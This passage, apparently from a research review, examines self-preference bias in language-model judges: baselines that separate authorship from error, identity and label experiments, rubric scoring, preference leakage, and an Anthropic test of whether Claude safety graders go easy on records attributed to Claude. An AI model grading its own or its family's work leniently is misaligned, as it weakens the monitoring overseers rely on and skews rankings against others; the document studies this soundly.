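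Claude Sonnet 4.5's result differs from Ansari and colleagues' finding that two newer Claude models ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did. The two studies used different models, tasks and standards of quality. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrated Claude's answers, Claude's answer would often be the weaker one in an "equal" pair, and Claude would be right to reject it. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer typically differed by 0.38 points, more than the 0.25 that separates equal from unequal pairs. However, when three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, their groups agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs, even though the researchers had picked hard cases.

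Subtracting the second share corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers. It does not remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their definition counts every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer as the target once. A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders chooses the target in one of the two cases, whatever its tastes, so the second share is half the proportion of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that likes numbered lists, and writes them, would get a positive score even if it liked other models' lists just as much.

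Giving other judges the same pairs could show whether they also choose LongCat's answers. If they do, the answers may have a general appeal that the scoring didn't measure.

### When the judge doesn't know the answer

Both of these methods test whether a judge chooses its own answer too often, but not whether it would make the same mistake with an answer it didn't write. The harmful rate has this weakness too, because it covers only questions that the judge got wrong. These tend to be hard for the judge, so it will often misjudge the answers no matter who wrote them.

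Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, presented at ICML, proposed a baseline that takes this into account. They take a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, and record how likely the judge is to choose its own wrong answer. They then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model, keep the correct answer the same, and ask again:

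excess = rate of choosing its own wrong answer − rate of choosing another model's wrong answer

In an invented example, a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time, and chooses other models' wrong answers 55% of the time on the same questions. The 60% rate alone would overstate self-preference, because the judge is bad at these questions and only the 5-point difference can be due to authorship. If it chose other models' wrong answers 70% of the time, the difference would be −10 points, and the judge would be less likely to choose a wrong answer when it was its own.

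If several other models also got the question wrong, the researchers average the judge's choices over those models. On open-ended tasks, a "wrong" answer is one that a panel of models ranked below the reference.

### How many earlier findings survived

Roytburg and colleagues used this baseline to repeat four earlier sets of experiments, including those of both Chen teams. They used nine data sets, sixteen models and 37,448 comparisons. The table averages their published results for the judges on each task. The last column counts the results in which the excess was significantly above zero.

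| Task | Results | Chose own wrong answer | Excess | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 | 39.4% | +2.0 | 2 |
| Facts | 11 | 49.1% | +6.9 | 7 |
| Code | 11 | 32.7% | +4.4 | 7 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 |
| Everyday requests | 8 | 38.4% | +6.6 | 5 |
| Translation | 3 | 32.2% | +4.8 | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 35.0% | +11.0 | 3 |
| News summaries | 4 | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 |

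Twenty-eight of the 54 results were significant, which the paper's abstract reports as 51%. Chance alone would produce about three, so some judges favour their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers. The average excess among the 28 was about 10 points, and the largest was 23.3, for Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions.

Some of the other 26 results rest on too few examples to rule out bias, because strong models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points on mathematics narrowly missed significance with 29 examples, while Llama-3.1-8B's excess of only 1.0 point on code was significant with 107. But the excess was zero or negative in 21 of the 54 results, and more data would be unlikely to show strong self-preference in many of those.

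The baseline also changes which models look biased. Without it, the smallest models had the worst results on everyday requests. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own worse answer 49.8% of the time, but it chose other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. This is strong evidence that its high gold-judgment score came from guessing. Among the Qwen models on this task, the excess over the baseline was close to zero or slightly negative up to 3 billion parameters, then rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. It is therefore doubtful that larger judges are less biased, at least in this series. They make fewer errors overall, but authorship seems to matter more in the errors that remain.

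Reasoning before the verdict also looks less useful for reducing self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to judges that reasoned first, self-preference fell in some cases and rose in others, particularly for Qwen models and on factual questions. Yang and colleagues found that having judges explain their reasoning first sometimes slightly raised bias in the four judges they tried it on, whereas having them compare answers one quality at a time lowered it. Reasoning may still be worthwhile because it makes verdicts more accurate.

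### Are the wrong answers really equal?

The baseline works only if, authorship aside, the judge would be as likely to pick the substitute answers as its own. This may not hold, because a judge that repeats its own error will reject a substitute with a different wrong answer even if it has no preference for its own writing. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's, the results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. Repeated errors therefore don't seem to explain the whole excess, but a judge may also find its own wrong reasoning easier to follow than another model's reasoning to the same answer.

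Substitutes from the judge's own family could hide self-preference if the judge also favours them. Leaving them out raised the average excess in one analysis from 2.0 to 2.3 points, so this problem was small. Judges and their substitutes also had similar success rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85.

The match is weakest for news summaries, where a summary can be slightly or much worse than the reference. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. The judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 may have preferred the substitutes because they were better than its own summaries, even if both were worse than the reference. The excess of −20.7 points is therefore poor evidence that these judges are biased against themselves.

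Roytburg and colleagues also offer evidence from the judges' uncertainty, which they measure by entropy. Entropy is 1 when a judge splits its probability evenly between two answers and 0 when it is certain. Judges that were uncertain about their own wrong answers were about as uncertain about other models' wrong answers, which the researchers take as a sign that self-preference isn't what drives the uncertainty. But the excess itself is much better evidence, because entropy does not show which answer the judge favours. A judge that chooses its own wrong answer 60% of the time and another model's 40% of the time has an entropy of 0.97 in both cases, despite an excess of 20 points.

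### What the 89.6% means

The best-known number from this work is 89.6%, but Roytburg and colleagues describe it in conflicting ways. In the abstract, they write that the 51% of examples that stay significant cover "89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if the surviving half contained nearly all of the bias. The ICML page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeats the abstract and adds a lay summary, in which they write that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances, which suggests that only one finding in ten survived.

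Their published results support neither reading. The figure is an average of relative reductions, which they calculate for each judge and data set:

relative reduction = (rate of choosing its own wrong answer − excess) / rate of choosing its own wrong answer

In the invented example, the rate is 60% and the excess is 5 points, so the reduction is 55/60, or 92%. The average reduction is 89.6% across the 50 results that are not for news summaries, and would be 93.5% with the summaries included. The 89.6% figure means that a typical judge chose other models' wrong answers at about nine tenths of the rate at which it chose its own. The paper's introduction describes the figure roughly this way, as the average share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty.

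The average gives equal weight to results based on 20 examples and those based on more than 2,000. It also includes reductions of over 100%, which occur when a judge chooses other models' wrong answers more often than its own. These offset judges that kept a substantial bias. The absolute numbers are easier to interpret. In the same 50 results, judges chose their own wrong answer 38.8% of the time on average, 4.8 points more often than they chose other models' wrong answers.

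A large reduction was also predictable, because a judge that picks at random chooses its own wrong answer half the time, and the baseline removes all of that. The 89.6% reduction therefore reflects how the older measure counted errors as much as it reflects the judges' behavior. Self-preference could still matter, since an excess of 10 or 20 points could decide many close comparisons.

### Corrections to one's own draft

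In June 2026, researchers tested whether models resist valid corrections to text they have written. They used IFEval, a collection of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. A model wrote a draft, and the program confirmed that the draft broke a requirement and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit, either in the conversation where it had written the draft or in a new one, where it saw the draft as a fresh reader.

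Models that had written the original text were no more likely than fresh models to reject corrections to it. Across 85 comparisons and four model families, their rejection rate was 5.1 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). The researchers could not rule out differences smaller than about 13 points. When the models that had written the text rejected a good edit, 97% of the reasons they gave concerned faults in the edit rather than a preference for the original, although these stated reasons may not be what determined their decisions.

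This design controls well for quality, since the draft, the edit and the model are the same in both conditions. But a model that accepts an edit to its draft might still favour its own answer over a rival's, because the edited text is still mostly its own. If self-preference comes from favouring a familiar style, it would have little effect here, since two versions of one draft are similar in style.

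The decision is also easier, because an edit that adds a missing paragraph solves a definite problem, while a judge comparing two long solutions may have no idea which is correct. Developers also train models to cooperate with requests for changes, and a general readiness to agree would make both authors and fresh readers more likely to accept an edit. Finally, the author in this experiment could see from the conversation that it had written the draft, whereas the judges in most of the other experiments saw unlabelled answers. The null result is therefore evidence that models aren't strongly attached to text they know they wrote, but it doesn't show whether a judge will favour an unlabelled answer that resembles what it would have written.

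## Changing the name or the wording: experiments on the cause

A judge may favour its own answer for several reasons. The answer may be labelled as its own, or the judge may recognise its own writing without a label. It may also prefer any familiar text, and its own text is usually the most familiar. Hiding names would remove only the first cause. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing the name or the wording and keeping everything else the same.

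### Telling a model who it is

In 2025, researchers ran 72 experiments on how models treat their own names, using about 41,000 queries to eight models. In the main task, a word-association test, the prompt listed eight good words, such as "joy" and "smart", and eight bad ones, such as "war" and "dumb", and asked the model to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each. A choice counted as self-preferring if the model wrote its own name next to a good word or its rival's name next to a bad one. A model with no preference would score 50%.

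On the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, models most often gave themselves all the good words and their rival all the bad ones. But when the researchers sent the task to GPT-4o through its API, the interface that programmers use, the preference disappeared. ChatGPT's website apparently adds hidden instructions that begin by stating that the model is ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. Without those instructions, GPT-4o doesn't clearly identify which model it is. When the researchers added that opening sentence to the API version, the preference came back.

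They then gave models false identities. The table shows how often two models favoured their real maker in word associations with company names.

| Model and comparison | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 90.7% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85.2% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 74.0% | 13.3% |

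The models even favoured a made-up company after the researchers told them they were "Kingo", its product. They can't have learned that preference from anything written about the company. But reputation had some influence. GPT-4o favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's Sam Altman even when it had the ChatGPT identity. It favoured Altman in 38.0% of its choices with that identity and in 9.0% with the Gemini identity.

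These models may have been playing a role, answering as they would expect ChatGPT or Gemini to answer. The researchers argue against this with a version of the experiment that used pronouns instead of names and gave the models no identity. Both models tested still paired words like "me" and "myself" with good words. This rules out an assigned role, but the pairing may have a simpler explanation than self-regard. If people tend to write more kindly about themselves than about others, a model could learn from their writing to associate "me" with good words.

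A judge that is called through an API and not told which model it is may be unable to identify its own name, so showing it the names need not make it favour itself. This may explain why showing the names did not increase the judges' bias in the medical study. A harness that tells a model which model it is could increase self-preference, which fits Claude's much stronger preference for itself inside Claude Code.

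### Job candidates and medical software

The researchers also tested whether identity affects advice. They posed as managers who wanted an opinion on a job candidate, a security program or a medical chatbot. Each description praised one model and criticised another. One candidate believed that GPT-4 Turbo would revolutionise life on Earth and that Claude was mediocre and overrated. The models rated the candidate or product on scales from 1 to 7.

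When assigned the ChatGPT identity, GPT-4o gave an average score of 5.17 to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When assigned the Gemini identity, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. Across all three tasks, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its tests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 8 of 12.

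The effects were small in absolute terms. Calculated from the published averages, the matching option's advantage was about 0.11 points for job candidates, 0.14 for security software and 0.20 for medical chatbots. The researchers consider the effects statistically large because the models' ratings varied so little. They estimate that the ratings favoured the matching option 65.6% of the time, and telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed that. An advantage of this size could decide between two similar candidates, but would seldom be enough for a poor candidate to win.

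Factors other than identity also influenced the ratings. Even under its real identity, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the medical chatbot powered by Claude slightly above the one powered by Gemini (4.10 against 3.96). Giving it the Claude identity widened the gap to 4.09 against 3.72.

These descriptions test how a model responds to praise and criticism as well as to names. An orchestrator that reads a plain list of models sees no praise or criticism, so identity could have a weaker effect on its choices.

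### Labels without brand names

In a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues, three commercial models acting as judges gave higher scores to blog posts labelled as Claude's and lower scores to posts labelled as Gemini's. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to mark itself down, but both could have been responding to the reputations of the two names.

Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They also removed the models' writing style from the comparison by having them choose ready-made sentences instead of writing stories. From 200 sentences about events, characters, settings and style, ten models each picked the 20 they considered most useful for a story. Each did this 30 times. A simple program could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance,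 so each model had recognisable tastes.

The ten models then scored all the selections, without labels, from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's among the best. Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points lower. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost the same scores to everything.

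Excluding judges after seeing their scores is a reason for caution, but a second analysis that included all ten judges and allowed each its own bias also found no significant average preference. The estimated spread between judges was still substantial (0.41 to 0.63, depending on which quality they rated), so some may have favoured their own selections and others marked them down.

For the labelled test, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with another model's selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Each judge then scored every selection twice, once labelled "your own" and once labelled "another language model", so half of the labels were false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled "your own". The effect was largest for dimensionality, or how much the elements of the story depend on one another (0.57), and smallest for coherence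 (0.29).

The true source of a selection made almost no difference to its score. Judges gave an average of 4.92 to their own selections and 4.91 to other models' when both were labelled "your own". This is partly because the researchers had matched the pairs on each judge's own scores, which would have removed most of any preference the judge had without labels.

The next table compares each judge's labelled scores with its unlabelled ones.

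| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
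| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled as another model's, but the labels affected them differently. Claude and DeepSeek raised their scores for work labelled as their own and made no reliable change to work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's and made no reliable change to work labelled as its own. Qwen3.6-35B had the largest gap between the two labels, even though it had marked its own selections down when it saw no labels, so how a judge scores its own unlabelled work is a poor guide to how it will respond to a label.

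Averaged over the ten judges, the "your own" label added 0.15 points and the "another language model" label subtracted 0.28. Nearly two thirds of the effect is therefore a penalty for the other model, which may reflect a bias against language models in general more than self-preference. Chae and colleagues cite a study in which judges preferred work labelled as an expert's or a human's to work labelled as a language model's. Adding a label such as "a person's selection" would help show how much of the gap is due to self-preference.

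### When labels matter less

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test with 90 research proposals written by the ten models. A model outside the group had rewritten them all in a similar style. The "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and the novelty score by 0.24, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

The overall effect was about 2% of the scale's range for research proposals, compared with 7% for story selections. The coding agents in *The Quiet Bundling* also showed little preference for code labelled as their own. Labels may matter less when a judge has firmer evidence of quality, such as whether code works. But the studies used different models and labels, so the comparison is only suggestive.

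Anthropic tests for this bias in its own models because it uses Claude to grade how safely new Claude models behave. A grader that favours Claude could miss bad behaviour. Anthropic described the test in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of that model.

The grader reads records of an agent's work and scores the agent's behaviour from 0 to 10. In some records the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading a user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributes each record either to Claude or to another company's model. The records really come from a small Claude model that is not one of the graders, so the test measures how graders respond to the label rather than whether they recognise their own work. Anthropic runs the test with and without telling the grader that it is Claude, and with and without reasoning before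 the score.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards records attributed to Claude, especially when the instructions reminded it that it was Claude. This agrees with the experiments on assigned identities. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reported no measurable bias in that model and a small one in Opus 4.7, of at most 0.4 points. That is about 4% of the scale, close to the 5% gap that Chae and colleagues found for Opus 4.7 with different material and anonymous labels.

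Some of the leniency towards Claude could come from its reputation, since other companies' judges have also given higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. Anthropic could check this by giving the same records to graders from other companies.

The label test is also a weak basis for one of Anthropic's arguments. Opus 4.7 graded Opus 4.8's behaviour against Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and Opus 4.8 scored highly. Anthropic acknowledges that a grader may favour a model that reasons as it does, but cites the label test as a reason to doubt that this bias raised the scores much. The test deliberately excludes similarity in reasoning, so it can't show how much that similarity matters.

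### Recognition and predictability

Most judges see no labels, so any preference for their own answers must come from the text. In one of two early explanations from 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that models favour their own text partly because they recognise it. They trained models to recognise their own text and found that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured that text.

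Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word (strictly, each token) in a text, and perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of words and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to word *i*. If the model assigned every word a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, the same as choosing between two equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. A model tends to write words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for that model, and text from a similar model may too.

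If self-preference requires recognition, a judge should favour a sibling model's answer only when it mistakes the answer for its own, but if predictability is enough, it should do so whenever the two models write alike. The preference for siblings' answers in the medical study therefore fits predictability better, unless the judges mistook those answers for their own. That remains possible, because nobody asked them which answers they thought they had written.

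Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled test counts against predictability as the cause of self-preference. Each model chose consistently, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, but on average the judges did not prefer them. This is a weak test of Wataoka and colleagues' idea, which concerns the wording of a text. Every selection consisted of sentences that someone else had written, in random order, and a sentence that a model selects as useful for a story is not necessarily predictable to that model. The researchers did not report the perplexity of the selections.

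### Replacing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, presented at AAAI 2026, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to reduce models' recognition of their own writing by changing the text. Five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their answers. The models then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, in both orders. Mahbub and Feng kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the order was reversed.

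The researchers also asked the judges, in a separate prompt, which of the two answers was their own. When their own answer was the wrong one, judges that said it was theirs also tended to prefer it (correlation 0.63).

This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes preference. Suppose a judge mistakenly believes that option B is correct, and one of the answers argues for B. Agreeing with that answer could lead the judge both to prefer it and to guess that it wrote it, even if the judge doesn't recognise its own writing.

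Changing the wording is a better test because it leaves the chosen option in place. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The judges became less likely to identify their own answers and less likely to choose them when those answers were wrong. The table gives the results for four other judges.

| Judge | Identified its own answer | Chose its own wrong answer |
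|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 71.7% → 68.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 71.2% → 67.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 39.4% → 36.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 73.2% → 66.5% |

The changes are modest but all go in the same direction. Lower answer quality probably doesn't explain them, since people who compared the original and edited versions of 500 answers found no difference in quality. The same edits also affected the judges' verdicts much less when the judges compared answers by two other models than when the edited answer was their own.

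Mistral's results are hard to explain by recognition. It identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, so it either usually attributed them to the other model or gave inconsistent replies. Yet it chose its own wrong answers more often than the other three judges chose theirs, and the synonyms reduced its rate the most. A model may respond to features of its writing that it can't report when asked. If so, asking it which answer it wrote is a poor way to measure what influences its verdict.

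Replacing words also makes a text less predictable, so the result supports Wataoka and colleagues' explanation as much as Panickssery and colleagues'. If a judge gave each word of a 50-word answer a probability of 0.5, the answer's perplexity would be 2.0. Replacing two of the words with synonyms that each have a probability of 0.02 would raise it to about 2.3, if the other words kept their probabilities. Mahbub and Feng borrowed the idea for their edits from methods that detect machine-written text. Those methods rely on a similar effect, in which small changes raise perplexity more when the model measuring it also wrote the text. That would also explain why the edits affected judges more when the answer was their own. To separate the explanations, the researchers would have had to measure perplexity as well as recognition.

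They found a similar pattern on programming tasks. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters compared their own wrong programs with correct ones from rival models, before and after another model restyled the judge's code without changing what it did. When the rival was GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B picked the correct program in 22.7% of cases before the restyling and 54.5% after it. In two of its six match-ups, its accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points although its recognition rate stayed the same. Each of these figures probably comes from only a few programs, but they are another sign that a judge's preference can change even when its measured recognition does not.

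Replacing words with synonyms makes a judge less likely to choose its own answer, which helps when that answer is wrong but can hurt when it is right. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest. Developers who use a strong judge should therefore check its overall accuracy before adopting the method.

### Rewriting the rival's answer

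Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. The judges became better at identifying their original answers and chose their own wrong answers more often. If style were the whole cause, removing more of the difference in style should have reduced the preference further.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the answers share the same style, a judge picks the one it agrees with. The judge got these questions wrong itself, so it agrees with the wrong answer. They call this "shared belief" and doubt that anyone can remove it completely, since a judge can't assess an answer without relying on its own view of what is correct.

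The result counts against a narrow version of the predictability explanation, in which only phrasing matters. If that version were right, the paraphrase should have made the rival's answer more attractive to the judge by making its wording more familiar. But perplexity also depends on content. If the judge's own answer is that the village chief told the truth, it may assign a low probability to a sentence that calls him a liar, however the sentence is phrased. Predictability could therefore explain both results if the judge assigns a higher probability to its own claims as well as its own wording.

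The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's argument. A model that had misunderstood the passage had to restate a correct explanation of it, and could have left out the decisive detail. The human quality check focused on the synonyms. If judges from other companies also liked the paraphrased answers less, poor paraphrasing would better explain the result.

In another test, Mahbub and Feng separated the judge's writing style from its belief about the answer. They had the judge write an explanation for the rival's correct option and the rival write one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when they had written the explanation for it. The weaker judges became more likely to stay with their wrong option when the rival had explained it.

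Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that stronger models recognise and favour their own writing, even when it argues against their original choice. Differences in quality would produce the same pattern. A strong model probably writes better explanations than most of its rivals, and a weak model worse ones, so an impartial reader might also choose the stronger model's explanation in both cases. Verdicts from other models on the same pairs would again help to distinguish self-preference from a difference in quality.

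### Which explanations compete

Judges change their scores when only the label changes, and many favour their own answers when there is no label. The label and the text can therefore both affect the same evaluation, and their effects can add up. Hiding the author is worthwhile when the prompt would otherwise reveal it, as when a harness asks a model to review a draft presented as its own, but this doesn't remove any effect of the text.

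Recognition and predictability are competing explanations for self-preference when text is unlabelled, but there is only weak evidence that recognition is necessary. Mistral favoured answers that it could not identify as its own, and judges in the medical study favoured their siblings' answers. Panickssery and colleagues' training experiment remains the best evidence that recognition contributes, because it changed recognition directly. Predictability fits more of the results, but partly because almost any preference for an answer could come from the judge finding some part of it probable.

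On questions with a right answer, a third possible cause is that the judge favors an answer because it agrees with it. This explanation has the least to do with whose answer it is. In tests that replaced a judge's wrong answer with another model's, agreement accounted for much but not all of the preference on these questions.

A more decisive experiment would compare the judge's own answer with answers by other models that reach the same conclusion and have the same perplexity for the judge. If the judge still preferred its own answer, neither agreement nor predictability could explain the preference, and recognition would be the likely cause. If the preference disappeared, recognition would not be needed to explain it.

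Orchestrators usually choose a model before they see any of its work on the task, so they can't recognise its answer or find it predictable. They can rely only on the model's name, its description and whatever they learned about both in training. A reaction to names could explain why some orchestrators give extra work to helpers from their own family, but none of the delegation studies swapped the models' names while keeping their descriptions and abilities the same. Researchers could also use the test with false identities on orchestrators. If GPT-5 still sent most of its calls to GPT-5-mini when its instructions said that it was Claude, a preference for its own family's name would be an unlikely cause.

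## Effects on rankings and on job applicants

Candidates near the top of a leaderboard or in a pile of job applications are often closely matched, so even a small bias in a judge can change who wins.

### A two-point lead and a three-point bonus

On a hypothetical leaderboard, a model from the company Birch deserves 72 points out of 100 and a model from Alder deserves 70. Each judge scores accurately except that it adds 3 points to models from its own family.

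| Judges | Alder's model | Birch's model | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 70 | 72 | Birch |
| Alder's judge | 73 | 72 | Alder |
| Birch's judge | 70 | 75 | Birch |
| Average of these three | 71 | 73 | Birch |
| Average of two Alder judges and the outsider | 72 | 72 | Tie |

The bonus changes the winner only when it goes to the weaker model and exceeds the gap between the two models. Birch's judge picks the right winner but more than doubles the winner's lead. Averaging the three judges' scores restores the two-point gap because each company has one judge on the panel, but a company without a judge would be at a disadvantage. A Cedar model that deserves 72.5 would be the best of the three, but the panel would rank it behind Birch's model, which gets 73. The choice of judge can therefore decide a close contest, and coding agents often choose themselves as the judge.

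### Scoring by checklist

Replacing the overall score with a checklist, or rubric, can limit a judge's discretion. The judge reads one answer and decides, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion, such as containing no commas. It never sees two answers side by side, so their order can't affect its decisions, and it doesn't have to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether checklists also prevent self-preference.

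Twelve models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude) answered the same questions and judged all the answers. In two of the benchmarks, a program can check every criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with rules, such as one about commas. The researchers also took 177 problems with 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and the judges had to decide which tests each program would pass.

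For each judge, Pombal and colleagues took the criteria that an answer had really failed and calculated how often the judge marked them as met:

ratio = rate of false passes for its own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows six judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated models' code | Ratio |
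|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1 on this benchmark. On IFEval, eleven had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically clear, the larger being Qwen3-235B's at 1.30. GPT-5's ratio was higher, at 1.47, but it was based on only 32 failed criteria and was not statistically clear.

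GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is high partly because GPT-5 rarely misses other models' errors. Its own bugs may also be harder to spot, since strong models tend to fail in subtler ways. When Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both GPT-5 and a strong rival had failed, the ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B, so difficulty explains only part of the effect.

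As in other tests with checkable answers, repeated errors could explain some of the remaining effect. The model gpt-oss-120b was more lenient towards GPT-5's failed code (a ratio of 8.95) than towards its own, which self-preference can't explain. The cause could be errors that the two OpenAI models share, or bugs that are hard for any judge to see.

Among the nine open models, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they used a checklist, but checklists did no better than asking for a single score. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned more, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

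Pombal and colleagues also asked the open models which answers they had written. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 1.88 for answers that judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. This is evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference, though judges' agreement with the answers could produce the same pattern.

### Up to eleven points on a medical benchmark

The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, some of them subjective, such as the tone of a reply. No program can check these, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large models, one from each family, as the reference. They then calculated how far each judge's scores for each model differed from the reference, after subtracting the judge's general leniency.

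In a study by Pombal and colleagues, seven of the twelve judges gave themselves a bonus and the other five marked themselves down, though they describe a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9.

GPT-5's bonus would not have changed the winner, because the reference panel gave it 71.2 points and the runner-up, gpt-oss-120b, 63.0. The lower-ranked models were closer together, so a bonus of 4.6 points would have lifted Gemma 3 27B from fourth place, with 58.6 points, to second.

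Gemma 3 4B's judgments would have distorted the ranking much more. It raised its own score by 10.9 points and lowered GPT-5's by 12.5, which reduced GPT-5's lead over it from 23.5 points to almost zero. Poor judgment may explain part of this, because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones gives all models similar scores. But poor judgment should have raised the two Llama models' scores most, because their reference scores were the lowest, and Gemma 3 4B raised them by less than 2 points. It raised the two larger Gemma models' scores by 8.5 and 5.8 points, which suggests family preference.

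The measurements probably miss some of the bias because the reference panel includes a judge from every family. When Pombal and colleagues removed the OpenAI judge from the reference, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on most other topics, so benchmark designers could check those criteria first.

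### Judges and their students

A judge from another company isn't always independent, because developers often train models on text that another company's model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested whether judges favour such "student" models.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three larger models then judged the trained copies' answers to 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks of open-ended requests.

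In one comparison of Mistral students on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins and Gemini's student 44.9%. Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8% and its own 63.2%. Each teacher's student won when its teacher was the judge. To measure this, the researchers calculate a score for each student and average the two:

leakage = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

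GPT-4o's student had an average win rate of 45.95%, so its score is (55.1 − 45.95)/45.95, or 19.9%. The same calculation gives 16.9% for Gemini's student, and the average of the two scores is 18.4%.

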